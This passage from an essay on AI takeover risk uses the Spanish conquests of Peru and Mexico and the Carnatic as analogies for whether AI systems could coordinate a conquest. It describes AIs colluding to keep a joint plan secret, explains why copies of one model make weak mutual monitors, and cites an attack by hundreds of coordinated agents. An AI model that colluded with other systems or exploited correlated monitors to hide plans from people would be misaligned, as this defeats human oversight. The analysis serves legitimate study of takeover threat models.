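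Buterin and the writers he criticises disagree largely about this growth. If an AI that gained control of one company or country could use it to become much stronger within weeks, the independence of the others would protect them very little. If the others could see what had happened and had months to respond with their own systems, they would be much better placed than the Marathas, who had no help by 1818. Several centres are therefore safest when they are hard to capture, can watch each other, and will share what they see. Two rivals who hide their accidents from each other lose many of the benefits of division and still have its disadvantages.

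### Does the invader have to be united?

The conquerors of Peru were soon fighting each other, though Spanish rule survived. Diego de Almagro, Francisco Pizarro's partner, returned from Chile in 1537, claimed Cuzco as part of his share of the country, and seized it from Pizarro's brothers. They defeated him the following April at Las Salinas, outside the city, and executed him. In 1541 his supporters killed Francisco Pizarro in Lima. Pizarro's brother Gonzalo then led a revolt against a royal viceroy, who died in battle against him in 1546. The crown's forces executed Gonzalo in 1548.

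Kokotajlo finds this astonishing and asks why no local ruler played the Spaniards off against each other. Manco Inca tried to in 1537, when he negotiated with Almagro, but each suspected the other and the talks failed. The other Inca, Paullu, supported Almagro and changed sides after Almagro lost. By that time neither Inca controlled Cuzco or the coast, so they could help one Spaniard beat another but had little chance of getting rid of both.

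Invaders can apparently survive divisions among themselves much more easily after they have won than before. Pizarro and Almagro were still partners when the Inca empire was most dangerous to them, and they went to war with each other only after Manco had failed to retake Cuzco. Cortés had to fight a Spanish rival, Narváez, before his conquest was secure. While he was away doing so in May 1520, the men he had left in Tenochtitlan carried out the temple massacre, and within weeks he had lost the capital.

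The Spaniards also had a common king. A man who lost a quarrel in Peru could hope for justice from Spain, and however the quarrel ended, more Spaniards would arrive by sea. Handing the country back to the Incas would have ruined all the Spaniards there. Kokotajlo thinks they were probably united in the ways that mattered. This seems right, although it makes the case much less astonishing.

He expects AIs to be good at coordinating too, and to manage a conquest even while competing fiercely with each other. That is plausible for copies of one model, which would have the same aims and habits, but much less certain for systems from rival companies. The best evidence so far is the attack on Hugging Face, which suggests that hundreds of agents can act together. But they all ran on one company's models, so we can learn little from it about whether rival companies' systems would cooperate. It is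 also much harder to agree on how to divide a country than to agree to break into a website.

Similarity also makes a joint plan easier to keep secret. Suppose a hundred AI systems are considering such a plan, and each has a 2 per cent chance of revealing it to people. If they decide independently, the plan stays secret about 13 per cent of the time, but if they are copies that all make the same choice, it stays secret 98 per cent of the time. A company that uses many copies of one model to monitor each other therefore has far fewer independent monitors than it appears to have.

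If AI systems did not act together, people could in principle support some against others. But rivalry between outsiders has not always protected the people they compete over. In the Carnatic in the 1750s, each claimant thought he was using his European allies against his rival's, and within fifty years the East India Company had taken over the winner's country.
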